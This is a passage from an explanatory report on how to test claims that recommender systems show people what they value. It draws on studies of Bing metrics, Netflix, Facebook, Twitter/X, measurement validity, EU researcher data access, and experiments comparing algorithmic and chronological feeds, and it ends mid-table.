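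Data from similar users would be less helpful to the person who likes category 90. Other people's clicks might suggest that not everyone loves categories 0 to 19, but this person appears to love all of them. The system would need to detect that the person clicks for a different reason.

Real users would also be unlikely to behave like this for long. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail. Zobel and colleagues' simulated user inspects 20 disappointing films per list, for hundreds of lists, and never leaves. The simulations are good evidence that this kind of failure is possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

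### Evidence from outside the clicks

Something similar has happened on a real search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Microsoft's Bing that gave people very poor results. Two of the company's main measures of progress rose, distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more useful relative to the search results.

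Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting sessions per user instead, since satisfied people come back more often. Suppose someone visits ten times a month and makes two queries per visit. If worse results lead them to make three queries per visit but visit only eight times, total queries rise from 20 to 24 while sessions fall by a fifth. A computer can count sessions as easily as queries, so it could detect this failure automatically. Session counts would probably also reveal the category-90 failure once the user got tired of it.

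Cancellations could also reveal a failure in the earlier example of a streaming service, but only in a very large test. In Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's example, a test with about 2 million members in each group can just detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in cancellation rates. If one member in a thousand had a taste that a new formula could never find, and all of them cancelled as a result, the difference would be that size. The test would miss the failure if the taste were rarer or if the old formula failed in the same way. And a cancellation doesn't always mean dissatisfaction, since much of Netflix's turnover came from failed payments.

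Netflix (2024) has since acknowledged that a new model can score higher on the company's proxy for satisfaction and still make members less satisfied in the long run. Its engineers can discover this by comparing the proxy with later results from live tests, but the system in Zobel and colleagues' simulations has no later results to compare.

Platforms can measure liking more directly by surveying viewers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Meta compared the answers with the rules it had been using to infer interests from behaviour. When those rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. Meta also found that a match depends on the audio, production style, mood and viewer's motivation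 as well as the topic. A system organised by topic would leave out these other properties.

A survey like this would quickly expose the category-90 failure, because the user would give low ratings to films they had clicked on. It would be less useful for the hidden category. The ratings would confirm that the user likes some dramas and not others, which the clicks already show, but they wouldn't reveal that the difference has to do with Spain.

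Interviews can supply a reason that nobody thought to put in a survey. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, a study of Spotify, began with face-to-face interviews because the researchers had no list of the reasons people might open the app. They then used a large survey and the activity logs. *Developing Evaluation Metrics for Instant Search Using Mixed Methods* (Chandar, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2019) also started with interviews, about how people search for music, and then tested the resulting ideas on logs. The measures it produced were more sensitive than the click-through rate. In video streaming, Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023) point out that a session with little viewing may look like a failure even though the person was choosing something to watch with their family that evening. Once someone has explained this, engineers can look for it in the data.

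### What "undiscoverable" covers

Zobel and colleagues conclude that these failures are "undiscoverable (by automatic means)". This is true of the system they simulated, which keeps one average per category and measures success by clicks, because those averages can't show that a click doesn't mean the user liked the item. But the conclusion doesn't hold for every program that could analyze the same log.

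The user who likes category 90 always clicks on category 95 in random lists without category 90, but never in lists that contain both, because they stop before reaching it. Overall, category 95 gets a click in about 80% of random lists. If clicks were independent, as the system assumes, the chance of five joint appearances without a click on category 95 would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A program could run this check for every pair of categories. It would show that clicks aren't independent, but not why. A person who clicks on every film in almost every list should also make an engineer suspicious.

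Zobel and colleagues could reply that someone has to think of the check first. They accept that developers can fix any particular limitation once they know about it, and argue that there will always be others. This is probably right, but it is a weaker claim than that no automatic method could find the failures in their examples. Designers don't need to predict how an unusual user will behave to write such a check, because it tests an assumption they already know they have made.

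No check on the log can distinguish two users who leave identical records, as Ana and Ben would if the platform recorded only session length. The platform could survey them both automatically, but a person would have to choose the questions.

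## How can a claim about a recommender be tested?

A claim such as "we show you what you value" is too vague to test. The tester first has to decide what "value" means, how to measure it, what to compare the feed with, and what result would count against the claim.

Suppose the tester decides that a post has value if the user is glad a day later to have seen it. Users could then rate yesterday's posts from 1 to 5. An average of 3.6 would mean little by itself, because a different selection of posts might have scored higher. Researchers therefore need a baseline, often a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. If the posts in that feed average 3.5, the recommender has raised the average by 0.1.

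What a claim means depends on the baseline. "We show you what you value" could mean that the feed beats a random selection, beats the chronological feed or matches the best posts available. A platform that meets only the easiest of these standards hasn't necessarily done what it claimed.

The tester should write these decisions down before collecting any data, for example that the claim fails unless the ranked posts beat the chronological ones by at least 0.1. Otherwise a platform could measure many things and report whichever turned out well. Suppose a new ranking has no effect, and someone tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, where chance alone produces a "significant" result one time in 20. The probability of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One drawback of fixing the measure in advance is that an announced audit metric can become a target,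 as Burnat and Davidson point out in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026).

### Does watch time measure satisfaction?

Social scientists call abstractions like value and satisfaction "constructs". In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that computer scientists tend to confuse constructs with their measurements, and recommend that they borrow the checks social scientists use.

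One check is reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results as long as the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher. A model that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much. Watch time can fluctuate in the same way. Someone who goes hiking one week and is in bed with flu the next may watch ten times as much in the second week, even if their opinion of the recommender hasn't changed. Averaging over many people and weeks reduces this kind of noise.

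Averaging doesn't help if the measure is consistently wrong. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies them to watch time.

| Aspect | What to check | Watch time as a measure of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since people tend to abandon videos they dislike |
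| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | It omits regret, and treats 20 minutes as twice as satisfying as ten |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same concept? | It should rise and fall with viewers' later ratings |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other concepts? | It also rises with free time and the length of videos |
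| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that aren't part of it? | It should predict, for example, who recommends the app to friends |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we have good reason to believe? | It should fall if a platform fills feeds with bad videos |
| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | Creators may pad their videos |

A failure of discriminant validity can do serious harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care, which used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black patients had cost less to treat than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care, so the models were measuring access as well as need.

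Watch time similarly depends on free time as well as satisfaction. Suppose a nurse and a retired teacher enjoy their favourite programmes equally, but the nurse has a quarter as much time to watch. A platform that judges how satisfying programmes are by adding up everyone's viewing will give the teacher's tastes four times the weight of the nurse's.

To check convergent validity, the tester needs a second measure already known to be sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing one bad measure with another can be falsely reassuring. Their example is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which counts arrests instead of crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but this wouldn't show that any of them measured crime. Similarly, watch time would probably agree with session length, because both increase when someone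 can't stop watching. Agreement with ratings from the next day would be much better evidence.

Predictive validity is different from accuracy in forecasting watch time. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree, so watch time may be valid enough for some ranking decisions but not for others.

### Code, test accounts and donated data

Published code can disprove some claims without involving any users. If a platform said that paying for an account had no effect on ranking, a line of active code that multiplied paying authors' scores would refute it. Code is less useful for showing what people see, since that also depends on trained models and live settings, which X left out of its 2025 release. Internal documents can show what staff were trying to achieve at the time. Neither code nor documents can show whether users were glad to see the results.

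Researchers can observe a recommender's output with automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. For example, they might create two identical accounts and have one watch every cycling video to the end while the other skips them all. If the two feeds then differ more than the feeds of two accounts that behave identically, the difference must come from how the platform responds to the viewing. Researchers can control these accounts more closely than they could control real people. But a test account has no opinion of what it sees, and its behaviour may not resemble anyone's. An account that watches only extreme videos can show where the recommender would lead such a viewer, but not how many such viewers exist.

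Test accounts work well for checking claims about data. Large platforms offer research interfaces that are supposed to give researchers access to public posts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe how their team checked two of these interfaces during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The team recorded everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed its test accounts, then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces.

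Instagram's interface excluded 49.35% of the posts because their authors had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared about twice as often. The interfaces also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok sent 186 pieces of information to a web browser but only 32 to researchers, and the missing ones included many of the labels that show how a platform moderates or demotes posts. Researchers who relied only on these interfaces would therefore miss many of the posts and decisions they were studying.

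Donated data come from real users, who download their histories or install software that records their feeds. The data show what these users received, including things that researchers would not have thought to simulate. However, people who volunteer may be unusually interested in technology or unusually suspicious of the platform. A donated history also shows only what one person saw and clicked on, not what they would have seen under a different ranking.

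### Experiments on real users

A randomised experiment can show what would have happened under a different ranking. If testers randomly assign users either a chronological feed or the usual one, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. Any difference in how satisfied they are with their feeds is then due to the feed, apart from random variation, which the testers can estimate.

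Platforms run such experiments all the time, and sometimes let outsiders take part. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have worked with platforms to test chronological feeds and feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources. The platform can change any step of its system and include very many people, but it decides which experiments take place. If it offers a chronological setting, researchers can run a smaller experiment without its help by asking randomly chosen volunteers to use that setting.

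They can also use a browser extension, a small program that changes web pages as they load. An extension can record a feed, ask the user about it and move or hide posts. Li, Wertz and colleagues note that these studies require technical skill, money and willing participants. Extensions also can't change a feed in a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling. An extension can normally reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. It can test whether a different order would serve people better, but it can't recover the good posts that the platform eliminated when it cut billions of posts down to a few thousand.

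Even a well-run experiment can leave the cause unclear if it changes several things at once. Switching to a chronological feed usually removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and also reorders the remaining posts. If users become less satisfied, either change could be responsible. A third group that saw only posts from followed accounts, ranked by predicted engagement, would help separate the effects of the two changes.

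### Testing from the inside

Someone with access to the whole system can investigate why it showed or left out a particular item by switching off one component at a time and seeing whether the result changes. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *FunnelAudit* that this method misses most of the responsible components when several of them do overlapping work.

Researchers rebuilt a recommender from a published design. In one version, nine search methods each suggest up to 200 films, a formula merges the lists and keeps the best 200, and a ranking model picks the ten to display. For one real viewing history, the system left out *Mary Poppins*. Switching off one of the nine methods, SimpleX-I2I, made no difference, and that method had never suggested the film.

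Switching off three other methods also made no difference by itself. But when Li, Luo and colleagues switched off SimpleX-I2I as well, *Mary Poppins* came sixth. With only the other three off, SimpleX-I2I's support for rival films had kept *Mary Poppins* out of the 200 candidates.

Li, Luo and colleagues count a component as responsible for a result if switching it off would change that result, either on its own or after other changes that leave the result the same. To test this, their audit tries every combination of components and reruns all the later steps each time. They did this for 258,809 cases from three sets of real user data. Switching off one component at a time identified only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the data and the design of the system.

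A large platform couldn't test every combination of components this way. Nine components that can each be on or off give 512 combinations, but 30 would give more than a billion. It is also debatable how responsible a component is for an effect that appears only when three others are switched off. The audit can explain why *Mary Poppins* was missing, but that doesn't show whether this viewer would have enjoyed it.

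### Simulated users

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of users. Li, Wertz and colleagues created 15,000 simulated Twitter users, each with an age, gender and level of education, and excluded those that never reacted. They gave each of the remaining 13,835 users 20 feeds of 40 real posts. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, to simulate which posts each user would like, repost or comment on, and which authors they would follow.

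The simulated users reacted to news 0.03 times per feed on average. Adding two news posts to each feed raised this to 0.23, and putting those two posts near the top raised it to 1.62. Li, Wertz and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with the result of an experiment on real YouTube users, where each percentage point of extra news in people's recommendations raised the share of news in what they watched by 1.36 points. The equivalent figures for the simulated users' reactions were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

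This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two different platforms and two kinds of behaviour. No comparable human experiment supports the larger effect, which came from moving posts to the top. That effect may be exaggerated. A person scrolls through a feed, but the model reads it all at once as a long text, and language models can give too much weight to certain positions in long texts. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the simulated reactions went to the first three posts. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

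Simulated users would be even less reliable for testing whether a feed gives people what they value. A language model's rating of a post is a guess at what a person would say, so it is another proxy and needs the same checks as watch time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of language models as judges.

### What did the user choose?

People choose whom to follow and what to click on, so a tester can't blame the ranking for everything they dislike in a feed. If 40% of the posts in someone's feed are angry, compared with 30% of all posts by the accounts they follow, the ranking seems to have added ten percentage points, and the user's choices account for the other 30.

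However, the platform may have influenced those choices. Suppose it recommended half of the accounts the user follows, and 45% of posts from the recommended accounts are angry, compared with 15% from the accounts the user found independently. If both halves post equally often, the average is still 30%. But without the platform's past recommendations, the average might have been 15%, and the recommender's total influence would then be 25 points instead of ten.

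An experiment that compares a chronological feed with the ranked feed estimates the effect of changing the ranking now, for users whose networks and habits the old ranking helped form. It doesn't show what would have happened if those users had never had a recommender. New test accounts avoid this history, but they also lack real users' tastes and friendships.

### Surveys and small effects

The test at the start of this section relies on ratings, and people don't always answer accurately. Jacobs and Wallach cite research that found both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, but men did so more often and by a larger amount. An error matters less in a comparison if it is the same on both sides. If everyone adds half a point to every rating, both averages rise by 0.5 and the difference stays the same.

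But suppose people add half a point only to educational posts, because they like to think they enjoy learning. If 20% of the posts in the ranked feed are educational, compared with 40% in the chronological feed, the error adds 0.1 to the ranked feed's average and 0.2 to the chronological feed's. This would hide a true advantage of 0.1 for the ranked feed.

People also can't report problems they don't notice. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) invited 21 people to workshops where they examined a search engine's results. The participants identified several kinds of harm that tests by experts tend to miss. But when the results came from a more convincing ranking model, they trusted it, became less critical, and missed some deliberate manipulation. The study concerns search, but a feed that people trust could have the same effect.

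Another difficulty is that the effects may be small. Suppose each person rates some ranked posts and some chronological ones, and the tester calculates the difference between their two average ratings. Let d be the average difference across people, divided by the standard deviation of those differences, which measures how much they vary from person to person. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number of people, or pairs of ratings, should be about:

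n = (1.96 + 0.842)²/d² ≈ 7.85/d²

Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations requires about 240 pairs, and detecting a difference of 0.06 requires about 2,180. The second effect is a third as large, so the test needs nine times as many people. In the earlier example, where the ranked posts scored 0.1 higher, the tester would need about 785 people if the standard deviation were one point.

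A study that is too small can easily produce a misleading "no effect" result. With 240 pairs, a tester has about a 15% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The margin of error is about plus or minus 0.13, so a result of zero would be compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. A platform with eight million pairs, by contrast, could detect a difference of 0.001 standard deviations, which would be statistically significant but probably too small for any user to notice. This is another reason to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

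### Counter-profiling

In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt distinguishes two ways for outsiders to learn how a system profiles people. One is to get information from the company, which works only if the company is willing or the law forces it, and if someone can check that the information is correct and complete. The other, which she calls counter-profiling, is to collect data on the system's behaviour and infer how it treats people, much as the system profiles its users. She argues that counter-profiling is a better way to test makers' claims about their recommenders than giving users a setting to adjust.

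The Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU) used the second approach to check the results of the first. Facebook publishes a library of political adverts, while volunteers gave the Observatory data on the adverts that Facebook had shown them. The researchers found that many adverts were missing from the library. In 2020 Facebook threatened the researchers with legal action unless they stopped collecting the data. It also closed their accounts and disabled the connections that volunteers had used to donate data. In 2021 it changed its website's code, which made sponsored posts harder for outside researchers to identify.

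Hildebrandt suspects that Facebook curated the library to stop people gaming its algorithms or discovering how well its targeting worked. The missing adverts are consistent with that, but careless record-keeping could also explain them. People who relied on the library alone wouldn't have known that it was incomplete.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, had a similar dispute with Facebook over its study of Instagram's feed. Its volunteers installed a browser plug-in that sent it data on what Instagram showed them. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch announced that Facebook had threatened legal action, saying the project broke the company's ban on automated data collection and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch stopped the project because it couldn't afford a court case against such a large company.

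The privacy argument has some basis, since a person's feed contains posts by other people who haven't agreed to take part in research. But AlgorithmWatch's software automatically deleted other users' content, and Hildebrandt considers both of Facebook's claims "debatable if not far-fetched". Bekavac and Palmieri make a similar point about X, which cited confidentiality to restrict researchers while selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month. Selling access doesn't prove that the data are harmless, but it makes it hard to argue that they are too sensitive for researchers who have passed an official check. It is more useful to ask how to protect people's data during research, for example by removing names or keeping the data on secure computers.

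### Researchers' access to data

Independent researchers had lost two important data sources by the time Europe's new access rules took full effect. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, explains the two ways to get access. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), they can ask for other data, but a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" and then submit the request for them.

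Researchers can use public data, but platforms have restricted access to it. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that TikTok gives researchers from civil-society organisations more limited access than academics, and that most platforms' application forms may effectively exclude journalists. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to provide adequate access. Both companies disputed this (Tar, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*, 2025).

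In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access to data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the plan promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that X could still use technical measures to block automated collection. They needed automated collection to discover that half of the Instagram posts were missing from Meta's interface.

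Access to non-public data has been slower. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a team describes applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator replied that the application failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the researchers' status and of their independence from commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, reports that they had still approved none by mid-September.

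The delay matters because this route could give researchers the evidence that is hardest to get from outside the platforms. For example, researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, which may already show how changes in ranking affect users' survey answers as well as their clicks. But the law allows vetted access only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. A researcher studying whether adults are glad they saw what a platform recommended would have to connect that question to one of these risks.

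## Do people value what engagement-based ranking selects?

In Twitter's experiments, people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked their feed than when posts appeared in reverse-chronological order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also preferred the posts the algorithm chose.

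In February 2023, five months before Twitter became X, researchers recruited 806 American users who each followed at least 50 accounts. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed while hiding the screen from them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. They left out adverts, shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about every post. The main question was whether the person wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter, with yes, indifferent or no as possible answers. Other questions covered the emotions the post's author expressed and those the reader felt. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

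The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Suppose people say yes to 50% of chronological posts, are indifferent to 30% and say no to 20%. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.78. The increase of 0.06 standard deviations in the first row is then about 0.05 points, equivalent to about one post in 20 moving up a step, from "no" to "indifferent" or from "indifferent" to "yes". For political posts, the drop is about 0.14 points, equivalent to about one post in seven moving down a step.

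The algorithm's overall advantage is very small considering how much more information it had. A chronological feed uses only the list of accounts a user follows, while Twitter's algorithm also had a long record of what each person had clicked on, liked and replied to. Users liked the political posts it chose less than the newest political posts, so its overall advantage must have come from other subjects.

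The algorithm's political posts were also more partisan and more often hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the ranked posts, people felt worse about their opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). They also felt happier (+0.12), angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier but less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back. The algorithm seems to have been better at finding posts that provoke a reaction than posts people want.

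The volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every post, whereas someone scrolling might skip most of them. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only the first five posts in each feed, and when they used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, instead of the volunteers to judge the posts' emotions and politics.

### A feed built from people's answers

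Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 posts that person had rated. They kept the ten with the best ratings and broke ties at random. The posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and they were less partisan and less hostile.

However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other side. Suppose a Democrat is shown 20 posts, of which three insult Republicans and three insult Democrats. If the reader says yes to the posts insulting Republicans and no to those insulting Democrats, the new feed will have half as many insults but still include every insult aimed at Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly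 between this feed and the ranked one.

This could make people's feeds more one-sided, but the test had only about 20 posts to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. A reader who rejected every post from the other side might have accepted a polite one if the test had included any. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without giving people more posts from their own.

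A later study of young adults also suggests that the side effect isn't inevitable. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants arranged their own news feeds from a fixed pool of posts. Their arrangements had less in common with an engagement-maximising order than random arrangements did, but included about as much content from the other political side. One possible reason, according to the study, is that 30% of the people interviewed were political independents and so had less of a "side" to favour.

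How researchers ask people what they want also affects the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them, 29% preferred a baseline feed and 23% had no preference. When a structured manual method replaced the interview, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that was not significant. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore disappoint even people who know what they want if the questions were poor.

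### Friends on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, also looked for a gap between preferences and rankings, but in the treatment of friends from other racial or religious groups. They theorise that people show more bias when they act automatically than when they think, so an algorithm that learns from automatic behaviour will be more biased than its users want to be.

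They interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video call. Each user shared their screen and rated the posts by people that appeared in the first 60 items of their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. The users didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 who were asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

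Users rated posts by friends of their own race and of other races about equally. But among posts with the same rating, Facebook placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. This difference is small in a list of 60, but it put the least-wanted quarter of own-race posts slightly above the second-least-wanted quarter of posts by friends of other races. Agan and colleagues repeated the study with 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India and found a gap of 1.11 places between posts by friends of the same religion and posts by friends of the other.

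For 104 of the Americans, the interviewers also recorded the ten posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on.

| Set of ten posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| Posts the user rated highest | 44.7% |
| First posts in the News Feed | 50.5% |
| Posts the user had most recently reacted to | 59.9% |

The News Feed's share is between the share people said they wanted and the share in what they reacted to. We would expect this from a system that learns from reactions, but the share in what people reacted to also partly reflects the ranking, because people can react only to posts they have seen. Posts that users rated higher also tended to rank higher, so the ranking partly matched their stated preferences.

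People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends, showed no such pattern. Among 436 of the American users, Agan and colleagues could rule out that it ranked people of the user's own race more than about 0.19 places higher on average. They attribute this to people thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, a difference that a separate survey of 300 users confirmed.

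The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that the two features differ in other ways. They also measured preferences differently, asking users how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was. Familiarity and preference can differ, since a user may know a former colleague well but not want to hear from them.

### Choosing films against the clock

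Agan and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the effect of haste. Participants chose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Half the participants were told they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. The others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

The researchers then trained one algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the hurried ones, and had both rank films for the same users. In the table, "own-group advantage" means how much better a film did when the name of the person recommending it suggested the same group as the user.

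| | Advantage in choices, unhurried | Advantage in choices, hurried | Advantage in ranking, unhurried data | Advantage in ranking, hurried data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (981 people) | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points | 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment (753 white men) | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory well. In the second, hurried people showed no more bias than unhurried people, and neither group's bias was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices was again more biased than the one trained on unhurried choices.

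A ranking can make a tiny bias much more visible. Suppose people choose 18.2% of the films recommended by their own group and 17.8% of the others. Over 1,000 recommendations from each group, that is a difference of four choices, which is easy to miss among random variation. But an algorithm that ranks by predicted choices will put every own-group film above an otherwise identical film from the other group. This explains how the rankings could be biased when the choices barely were, but not why the hurried data produced the more biased ranking in an experiment where haste made no clear difference to the choices. The evidence that time pressure affects people's choices therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

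### Why the two audits disagree

Ranking posts by people's stated preferences would have shown them more posts from friends in other groups on Facebook, but on Twitter it showed them fewer posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, while favouring one's own race is more of an automatic bias.

That seems plausible, but the studies also measured different things. Race and religion were traits of the person who posted, whereas the Twitter study looked at the political side of the post itself. A Black friend's holiday photos needn't differ in any relevant way from a white friend's, so a user who thinks about it has little reason to prefer either. Someone who rejects a post that argues against their views is responding to what it says, and might still welcome the same author's holiday photos.

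The relationships also differed, because Facebook users had accepted all of these people as friends, while Twitter's ranked feed could include strangers. Many of the political posts in that feed were hostile. Neither study tested how Facebook users rate political posts by friends who disagree with them. Such a test would help show whether the politics or the hostility matters more.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

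Ratings of single posts don't measure how a ranked feed affects people over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

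The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
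| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no matching effect, which the researchers attribute to the algorithm changing whom people follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists. Switching it off doesn't unfollow anyone, so people who had followed such accounts earlier kept seeing their posts. Group size can't explain the difference, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, so an effect of switching off would have been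 easier to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues found some direct evidence of this in a smaller group whose feeds they recorded. After the experiment, they examined each person's chronological feed, whichever feed that person had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on, an increase of 60%.

The other possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed are different to begin with. They were slightly older and more educated, and the results held when the researchers adjusted for this. But they may also have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure, such as wanting more control.

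An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. It tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, so it couldn't have detected any earlier influence the algorithm had through the accounts people chose to follow. The Twitter audit probably misses part of the algorithm's influence for the same reason.

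The experiment's reported outcomes don't include how satisfied people were with their feeds, so they don't directly show whether users valued what they saw. The algorithm made people use X more, but their life satisfaction didn't change significantly. They could still have enjoyed X more, since seven weeks of a slightly better feed might be too small a benefit to affect how someone feels about life in general.

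### Replying to what one dislikes

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares the algorithm's choices with what people say matters to them. The researchers recruited 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 and measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring, were to each of them. They then used a language model to label which values each post in the users' feeds expressed.

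This gave the researchers several rankings of the same 19 values, which they compared using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts by the accounts they followed was 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. But the correlation between their values and those the algorithm favoured when it selected from these posts was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

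Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. The posts people liked or reposted expressed values that matched their own fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not.

| Reaction | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
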